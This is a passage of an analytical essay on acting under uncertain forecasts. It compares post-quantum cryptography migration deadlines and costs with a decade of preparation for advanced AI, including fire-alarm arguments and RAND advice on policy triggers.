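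Other governments chose similar dates. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and to finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for "Immediate" Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. ITPro adds a British milestone of 2031 for carrying out migration work. Under the European Commission's roadmap, member states are to start in 2026 and critical infrastructure operators are to finish by the end of 2030. Canada expects its federal departments to migrate their high-priority systems by the end of 2031.

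According to the latest survey, an organisation that finishes migrating in 2035 accepts a 28–49% chance that a quantum computer able to break its current encryption arrives first. That is the risk for digital signatures, which don't need to stay secret. The risk is closer to the survey's 20-year figure for messages sent just before the deadline that must stay secret for another ten years. The 2035 deadlines make more sense as estimates of how long migration takes than of when the machine will arrive.

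### Why the dates moved

In March 2026 Google set itself a deadline of 2029. Its *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* gives three reasons: better hardware, better error correction and lower estimates of how large a machine an attacker would need.

The size estimates have changed the most. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so a machine has to combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit, and researchers keep finding ways to do this with fewer. These are estimates of the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048:

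- 2012: 1 billion
- 2019: 20 million
- May 2025: fewer than 1 million
- February 2026: about 100,000

The first two figures come from Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. The third comes from Google researcher Craig Gidney. The machine he describes would have to run for five days without stopping, according to The Quantum Insider's *Google Researcher Lowers Quantum Bar to Crack RSA Encryption* (2025). The fourth relies on assumptions that Ivezic calls aggressive. Even so, better theory alone cut the estimate by a factor of 200 in about seven years.

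Physics World continues the series down to 10,000 qubits, citing a paper from the startup Oratomic. But that paper is about 256-bit elliptic curves, which are easier to break than RSA-2048, as the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) notes in *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the risk to cryptocurrencies, reports that the best machines of 2026 have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and puts the number needed to attack elliptic curves at 0.5 million to 320 million. Depending on which estimate is right, the machines have to grow by anywhere from about tenfold to more than 250,000-fold.

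Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, changed his advice after reading the Oratomic paper and one from Google. He had drafted an article recommending that engineers replace key exchange at once but spend the remaining years redesigning systems around the new signatures, which are much larger. He now thinks they should install the signatures as they are, because they may need to finish by 2029 instead of 2035. He says he cannot judge the physics. He argues that engineers should ask whether they are sure the machine will *not* exist in 2030, and that nobody outside the field can claim to know that when some experts are warning that it might.

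The US government changed its deadlines in June. The White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026) sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for key exchange in the most important federal systems and the end of 2031 for their signatures. It also calls for a rule that would require contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

*Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the budget director's instructions for carrying out the order, issued two days after it, gives agencies until 2035 to migrate their remaining systems. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* therefore overstates the change when it reports that the order brought the deadline for completing the federal transition forward from 2035 to 2030. Vought writes that steady progress may produce a code-breaking machine "in the coming decade". The order divides the work by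 how much harm a break would do, which is a sensible response to such a wide window. The defence department is stricter and plans to retire any system that has not migrated by the end of 2031, according to Quantum Computing Report.

### How far the migration has got, and what it costs

Web traffic is well ahead of everything else in the move to post-quantum encryption. In December 2026 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported that 73% of the human traffic reaching its network already had this encryption, according to Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. This protects messages against later decryption, but signatures still have to change, as do the internal systems of banks, hospitals and government departments.

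Hardware takes even longer to change. Some devices check that their software is genuine using a built-in key that the owner may be unable to replace. Valsorda had heard of no progress on post-quantum versions of the chips that let a remote computer prove what software it is running. New equipment for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

Most organisations have hardly begun to prepare. A survey published in January 2026 by the consultancy Bain found that 90% had no systems in place against quantum attacks, although 71% expected such attacks within five years. *Quantum Horizon* found that none of the twenty largest cryptocurrencies had fully migrated. US federal agencies are to spend 2026 and 2027 mainly listing where they use the old algorithms and planning how to replace them.

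The cost depends heavily on when an organisation starts. Vought tells agencies to make the change as part of upgrades and equipment purchases they have already planned, so that they pay little extra. An organisation that waits may have to scrap working equipment. The NSA gives the same warning about buying unprotected devices now, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. The larger signatures also add running costs because they take up more bandwidth. The executive order provides no money, so agencies have to find it in their budgets.

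### Paying to stop a machine that may never come

Some specialists think a quantum computer that can break RSA is a long way off, and a few doubt that anyone will ever build one. One respondent to the 2024 survey put the chance of one within ten years near zero. Another would not go above 50% for any date, reasoning that in 20 to 25 years physicists will either have succeeded or have found out what stops them. About half of the panel gave more than a 5% chance that no such machine will exist in 30 years. If no one ever builds one, much of the spending on preparation will have been unnecessary.

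The starting rule shows how strong those doubts need to be. Between the 10-year and 15-year marks, the latest survey's averages rise by 4 to 5 percentage points a year. If an organisation's migration and secrecy periods add up to between 10 and 15 years, starting a year later adds that much to its chance of being too late. At 3% interest, the delay saves 3% of the cost of migrating. It therefore breaks even when the loss from being late is about two-thirds of that cost (0.03 ÷ 0.045). Even if the experts exaggerate the yearly risk fivefold, the break-even loss is only about three and a half times the cost. A bank or an intelligence service would almost certainly lose more than that. A small firm whose secrets go stale within months has a shorter combined period and much less to lose, so it can reasonably wait for its suppliers to make the change.

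Waiting might still be worthwhile if it brought a clear warning in time, but the warning may be short or may not come at all. The hard part is making error correction work on a large scale, and after that the step from factoring small numbers to factoring large ones may be short. Sceptics point out that quantum computers have yet to factor even small numbers convincingly, which suggests plenty of notice. Valsorda quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's reply that this is like asking the Manhattan Project's physicists in 1943 when they would produce a small nuclear explosion. The first success could also be secret. Of the 22 experts who commented on covert research in the latest survey, most thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more. One respondent expects an answer within 20 to 25 years, but most organisations would have had to start preparing long before then.

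### A threat from another direction

RSA can also weaken without a quantum computer. In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with researchers at the University of California, San Diego and the French institute Inria, had found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys. Official standards no longer recommend this old version. *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes both weaknesses.

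One weakness is in the padding, the fixed data that a signature system adds to a message to prevent forgery. The padding gives no protection if an attacker controls about half or more of the block to be signed. The resulting attack is 1,600 times as efficient as the best earlier one, and in a test it took less than a thousandth of the computing power needed to factor the key. The other weakness is that an attacker factoring many keys of the same length can share the heavy calculations between them, which can cut the average computation for each additional key by a factor of 30. Neither weakness threatens keys of 2,048 bits or more.

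The quantum survey covers only quantum computers, not attacks like these, so its percentages are too low for a planner who wants to know when RSA might fail for any reason. It is hard to estimate how much too low they are. A late November rumour that an AI company had broken RSA-2048 proved untrue, as The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports. But on 2 December three US agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies did not name the systems and saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve, as Zvi Mowshowitz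 records in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

AI has found weaknesses in the replacements as well. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet in use. On 30 November the company published a quantum algorithm for attacking the mathematics behind two of NIST's standards. The algorithm beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses, but Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in this type of mathematics.

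The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of more than 20 cryptographers who assessed the results, advised against waiting for a better defence. Anyone who stops migrating stays on RSA or elliptic curves, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. The group recommended combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and building systems in which engineers can quickly replace an algorithm if it fails.

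In the spring, however, Valsorda had argued against pairing old signatures with new ones, because the extra complexity would delay the work and the old signature helps only if someone breaks the new one without a quantum computer. Anthropic's result does not weaken that argument, since its attack needs a quantum computer, which would also break the old signature. Pairing two different post-quantum schemes would protect better against such an attack but would make signatures even larger.

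### Why this case is easier than most

Despite those doubts, cryptographers have a remedy that they can install today and test against every known attack. Few planners facing an uncertain date have such a remedy. Cryptographers can also measure the lead time fairly well, because an organisation can list its systems, see which ones accept new software and look up when it will replace the rest. The survey defines arrival precisely, as a machine factoring a 2,048-bit number within 24 hours, although a government that had such a machine might keep it secret.

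Companies also have a stronger incentive to prepare than the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's games, who got back only a small part of the value of what they paid towards the shared defence. A company that replaces its encryption protects its own secrets, even if its competitors do nothing. But the computers it communicates with must also support the new method. This is why a few large firms such as Google and Cloudflare could protect so much web traffic so quickly, and why a hospital that exchanges records with hundreds of small clinics may take much longer.

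## Preparing for advanced AI as the forecasts shortened

Cryptographers can install defences against a quantum computer before anyone builds it. In the mid-2010s, people who worried about advanced AI had no comparable defence, and many of their colleagues told them it was too early to look for one. Most forecasts then put such AI decades away, while some prominent ones now put it within a few years. The past decade therefore shows what people did when the forecast window was wide and as it narrowed.

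### Too soon to worry?

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, explained his Mars comparison in an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, which was too far off for him to know how to work on the problem productively. He argued that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, because translation programs had been trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people.

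He kept using the comparison, for example at a conference covered by Higginbotham (2016) in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2017), he added that talk of evil AI was hiding a more serious problem, job losses.

Ng was making both a forecast and a claim about research. He could have been wrong about the date and still right that nobody could yet do anything useful.

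The AI researcher Oren Etzioni judged the threat from superintelligence by its expected arrival date alone. In his 2016 survey of AI experts, 67.5% expected it to take more than 25 years. He called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was worried anyway. By Etzioni's logic, they wrote, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also noted that Etzioni had not asked whether AI was a threat. Nick Bostrom had put that question to the 100 most-cited AI researchers, and more than half of the 29 who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly.

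The US government took a position closer to Etzioni's. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) quotes an October 2016 report in which the administration said it expected general AI to be at least decades away. The administration therefore concluded that long-term concerns should have "little impact on current policy", since the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. President Obama told *Wired* that if AI took three or five decades to arrive, later generations would see it coming and deal with it.

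The White House report also cited a survey in which half the researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. That matches Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which the median year for a 10% chance was 2022, six years after the report. Officials who planned for "decades" were using the middle of the forecast window and leaving out the earlier dates.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy argued that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and used this to justify funding work on the risks straight away. The White House could have accepted that estimate, because it left up to a 90% chance that transformative AI would take longer, but the two disagreed about how much preparation a 10% chance justified.

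A 10% chance spread evenly over 20 years is 0.5% a year. Suppose a programme costs $100 million, takes ten years and is certain to work. Under the starting rule, at 3% interest, starting now is better than starting next year if being late would cost more than $600 million (0.03 × $100 million ÷ 0.005). If the programme has only one chance in a thousand of preventing the loss, the threshold rises to $600 billion, which is still small for a catastrophe that could end civilisation. So Ng's doubt that research could be productive mattered more than his date, but it would justify doing nothing only if he were almost certain.

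### When 20 years stopped being soon

In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought advanced AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. People with "long timelines" saw no sign of it in the next 30. By 2025, forecasts from company leaders and traditional sceptics ranged from about three to twenty years, so a 20-year forecast, once considered short, was now at the long end of the range.

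In 2015, someone could agree that preparations would take 20 years and still see no hurry, because they expected advanced AI to be at least 30 years off. That argument fails for anyone who now expects it in 20 years, since the preparations would take up all the time left.

Toner's range fits people who argue about AI in public better than everyone with relevant expertise. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts still had an overall median forecast of around 2057, which would have counted as a long timeline in 2015 too. The change in meaning also makes old advice easy to misread. A plan written in 2018 for "short timelines" may have assumed 15 years to prepare.

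### Will there be an alarm?

Obama was counting on a warning, but a year later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) that there would be no warning that everyone accepted. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. Five out of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

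Yudkowsky thinks people stay because they are afraid of looking foolish. He considers a fire alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door. But everyone hears the alarm and knows the others have heard it too, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

Yudkowsky expected that people could always dispute the signs that advanced AI was near. Major inventions can look distant even to their inventors. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he and his brother flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw one. Yudkowsky chose these examples to support his argument, and he accepts that other people who said "fifty years" were right. Researchers also tend to judge the distance by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. When a machine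 does pass a milestone, people may conclude that the task was easier than they had thought, as many did after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997.

He once asked a panel of leading AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One was confident that no program would reach 80–90% on Winograd schemas, a test of pronoun puzzles where a recent result was 50–60%. Within weeks, a paper reported up to 70%. Programs passed 90% in 2019, so the panellist was probably right, but only by months.

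In a reply, Grace (2021) accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but doubts that they need one decisive event to overcome it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a person surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. Grace thinks real alarms help mainly by waking people up or by prompting someone in authority to order everyone out. She found no single alarm behind public concern about climate change, the ozone layer or genetic engineering. In each case a few people worried early, and others joined them as evidence accumulated. She admits that her evidence is largely videos, anecdotes and quick reading, but it is enough to show that societies sometimes act without an alarm.

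A commenter on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* replied that most risks may well lack a natural alarm, and that this is the problem. Creating common knowledge of a danger takes resources, so it will not happen unless someone has committed them beforehand. Grace partly agrees, pointing out that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance how much smoke should set one off, and can do so years ahead without looking frightened. Other people learn to leave when they hear the alarm.

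### What happened after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was the closest thing to an alarm so far. The model behind it was not much better than one developers had been able to use for months. But about 100 million people tried it within two months, so anyone worried about AI could assume that others had seen what it could do.

In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful AI systems. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that November.

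Yudkowsky had predicted that heads of major research groups would still ridicule fears about AGI when it was almost finished. Several have instead publicly endorsed them, and Sarma and colleagues report that some company leaders expect AGI within one to four years. Yudkowsky also imagined late sceptics objecting that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation, both of which AI can now do.

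He was more accurate about the lack of an agreed sign. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explanatory page on AI safety, gives the example of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which could have served as an alarm if people had agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow. They had not, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 without settling anything. Sarma and colleagues also find that no single milestone changed policy dramatically. In 2026, experts disagree even about whether AGI already exists.

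Grace's account of concern building gradually fits the events after ChatGPT better than a choice between acting on early signs of danger and waiting forever. Governments set up the institutes without any agreement about when advanced AI would arrive. But concern does not always keep building. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both kept evaluating AI systems but no longer had "safety" in their names.

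Belief in an early date also seems to have spread further than agreement about what to do. Many national security practitioners now expect AGI-like systems soon, but in Menon and Zhang's experiment, earlier dates did little to increase support for new policies.

Governments have responded fastest where they already had a plan. When US agencies confirmed AI's discoveries about encryption, the National Security Agency could order a faster migration the same day because it had the authority to do so, and operators already had replacement algorithms and a deadline they could bring forward. Grace thinks fire alarms often work this way. An AI system that escaped its developers' control would be harder to respond to, because there is no standard replacement for officials to order.

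### What early starters gained

When Dafoe first talked to Ord about "AI governance" ten years ago, Ord did not know what the term meant. According to Ord's essay for Forethought, the field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments are eager to hire them. If such a field takes ten years to build, one started only after ChatGPT's release would be ready in about 2032. That is before Ord's median date of 2038, but it may well be too late if the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues is right.

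This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of starting early, because money and recruits became much easier to attract after ChatGPT. But the new institutes needed experienced staff immediately. In 2024, for example, the American institute appointed Paul Christiano, who had been publishing on AI safety since before 2017, as its head of AI safety.

Philanthropists paid for much of the early growth. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to help start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University that Toner helped found. By Cook and Corlouer's figures, AI safety funders were spending at most about $120 million a year in 2022. For comparison, Sarma and colleagues put the cost of training a single leading AI model at $100 million to $1 billion.

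The technical work had mixed results. In a 2016 submission to the White House reproduced by MIRI, Bostrom's institute proposed four research topics:

- supervising AI when people can check only some of its work
- making sure AI does not resist interruption
- stopping AI from meeting the letter of its objective in harmful ways
- working out what people want from imperfect evidence

These problems still matter for today's systems, which counts against Ng's claim that nobody could do productive work so early. Progress on the last topic helped produce ChatGPT. In 2017, Christiano and others showed that an AI system could learn a task from people's choices between pairs of its attempts. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make its language models more helpful and less likely to give harmful answers. The method made AI easier to control but also a better product, which attracted investment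 and may have brought more dangerous systems closer.

Other early ideas addressed kinds of AI that developers did not go on to build. The company GoodAI told the White House that it would teach its system small skills in a careful order to make its behaviour more predictable. A Boeing employee warned that brain emulation would let the richest and most powerful people multiply their influence. Developers instead trained huge networks on text from the internet, so neither GoodAI's teaching plan nor a policy on brain emulation would have been much use.

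MIRI reported at the end of 2020 that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and it later shifted its main effort to policy and public communication. The researchers had made too little progress, which is different from solving a problem that turns out not to matter, but the money is lost in both cases.

These cases fit Ord's 2014 advice fairly well, since the people and organisations stayed useful more reliably than the specific research. But there are only a handful of them, and the evidence about AI governance comes from someone who helped promote work on AI risk.

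Even successful preparations can become outdated. Sarma and colleagues describe MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects that researchers introduced in 2020 and meant to be very hard. GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and the test was soon of little use for telling the best models apart. The organisations that evaluate AI still lack the resources to keep up. A government that paid for one good test in 2020 would have had to pay for a new one by 2023.

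### Which policies depend on the date?

Sarma and colleagues' 2026 report for RAND also offers advice on planning without a reliable date. They begin with the common argument that preparing too little is worse than preparing too much. If advanced AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, the money spent on expert staff and testing will still have done some good.

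They accept only part of this. The costs of too much preparation are harder to see, because nobody can count the research that a bad rule prevented. Strict rules may also favour large companies that can afford to comply, or hold back AI that would help defenders. And if any chance of catastrophe is enough to justify spending, the same argument can justify almost any amount. (The break-even calculation limits this, because it weighs each extra sum against the loss it is likely to prevent.)

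Their solution is to separate policies that make sense for any date from those that need a particular one, and then to choose a suitable signal for each area:

| Policy area | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise, testing and international forums | Now | Useful whenever AI arrives |
| Security and safety measures | When tests reveal a dangerous ability, before release | A model can be dangerous before it is on sale |
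| AI research, computing infrastructure and training | Continuously | Programmes take years, and stopping and restarting them is costly |
| Help for workers who lose their jobs | When employment or wages change | The effects are measurable |

For security measures, they advise planners to assume the earlier of the plausible dates. Building an unnecessary testing laboratory would do far less harm than being unprepared for a model that can help design a pathogen.

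The advice on jobs calls for earlier action than the table suggests. A government can wait for job losses before it pays benefits, but retraining schemes and new kinds of insurance take years to legislate and set up, so it has to build them before it knows whether it will need them. If AI replaced many kinds of office work at once, there might also be too few new jobs to retrain people for.

The advice on research is more debatable. Sarma and colleagues treat American leadership in AI as a goal and recommend steady support for AI research whatever the forecast. Someone who thinks faster development is the main danger would not consider this safe for every arrival date, because the support could make advanced AI arrive sooner.

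The White House had also claimed in 2016 that the right policies hardly depended on whether the long-term fears were justified. It used the claim to keep those fears from driving policy, while Sarma and colleagues use a similar one to recommend building capacity immediately. The claim therefore does not determine how much to spend. Sarma and colleagues also admit that many of their proposals will not be ready if advanced AI arrives in the next few years, so they advise starting with the quickest ones.

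The report should be used with some care because language models drafted most of it, with people directing and checking them. It also repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken finding about experts and non-experts, ten years after Sotala confirmed the error.

### Choosing a trigger

A trigger is an observable event that planners agree in advance will set off a review or an action. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks, and AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happens, planners who assumed a late date should reconsider that assumption.

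Elsewhere in the report, they warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, people argue about their significance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger leads only to a review.

A government can easily pick the wrong trigger for its preparations. In 2016, researchers told the White House what might show that general AI was getting close. Some suggested a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others suggested a single method that could handle problems which had previously needed several, or an algorithm that could apply what it learned to many new tasks. Large language models had arguably met the last two descriptions by the early 2020s, but household robots are still far behind, so a government that had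 chosen the robot as its trigger would still be waiting to prepare.

The proposed trigger for AI research has a different weakness: outsiders cannot see it. AI companies hold the best data on how much of their research is automated, and competition gives them reasons to keep it private. Sarma and colleagues want companies to record this data in a common format so they could share it with regulators if necessary. Even then, an automated share above 50% would not prove that progress was speeding up, because companies may need more automation just to maintain the present pace.

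A review may also end in another postponement. Yudkowsky noticed that people who planned to donate to MIRI "next year" were often still planning to do so a year later. He advised anyone who wanted to work on AI safety later to spend a couple of hours every six months writing the best plan they could, and to publish it so that they would be embarrassed if it showed no effort.

Planners could also attach a modest default to the trigger, such as extra testing before release, which would take effect unless the review rejected it. AI companies' own safety frameworks already work in a similar way, requiring stronger protections once a model shows certain dangerous abilities. But the companies can rewrite those frameworks, so the default would bind them only if an outside body controlled it.

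### Objections to acting on an uncertain date

Some objections are to making rules too early. In 2016 the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told the White House that runaway AI was entirely speculative and that officials should not present it as a known risk. A law based on a mistaken picture of AI could last for decades, and such mistakes are easy to make, judging by the failed predictions about how developers would build it. This is a good reason to delay detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to delay research or testing, which a government can redirect. Stephen Smith, who responded for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, drew a similar distinction. He thought fears of superintelligence rested on false perceptions and opposed curtailing AI research, but he also called for urgent work to make AI safer.

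People can also stop heeding warnings, as Ord fears will happen if the year of the *AI 2027* scenario passes quietly. Grace's examples support his worry. She collected messages from people ignoring fire alarms in an airport, a hospital and their own homes, and she became fairly relaxed about alarms herself after several went off in an Oxford dormitory. Giving a range of dates should help, though some readers will remember only the earliest. Starting with measures that have other uses probably helps too. Better computer security is worth having even if 2027 is uneventful, but people who gave up their careers to prepare for that year would have more reason to feel misled.

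Early forecasts might even be partly self-fulfilling. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up development. They compare this with Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the industry. Keeping short forecasts private would not solve the problem, because AI companies already make their own, and governments would then have less warning than the companies. But people who publish an early date should expect investors, as well as regulators, to read it.

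People can also use the uncertainty as an excuse. Ord worries that if ministers hear that any date from next year to the end of the century is credible, they will choose the one that suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as normal because experts also consider it credible that nothing will happen. People can misuse an early date in the same way, for instance to justify a race to build AI before a rival does. One safeguard is to ask anyone who plans for a single date what would be ready if AI came at another. On Ord's forecast, there is about a 1 in 5 chance that AI will arrive by 2031, when a minister who prepares only for 2045 might not be ready.
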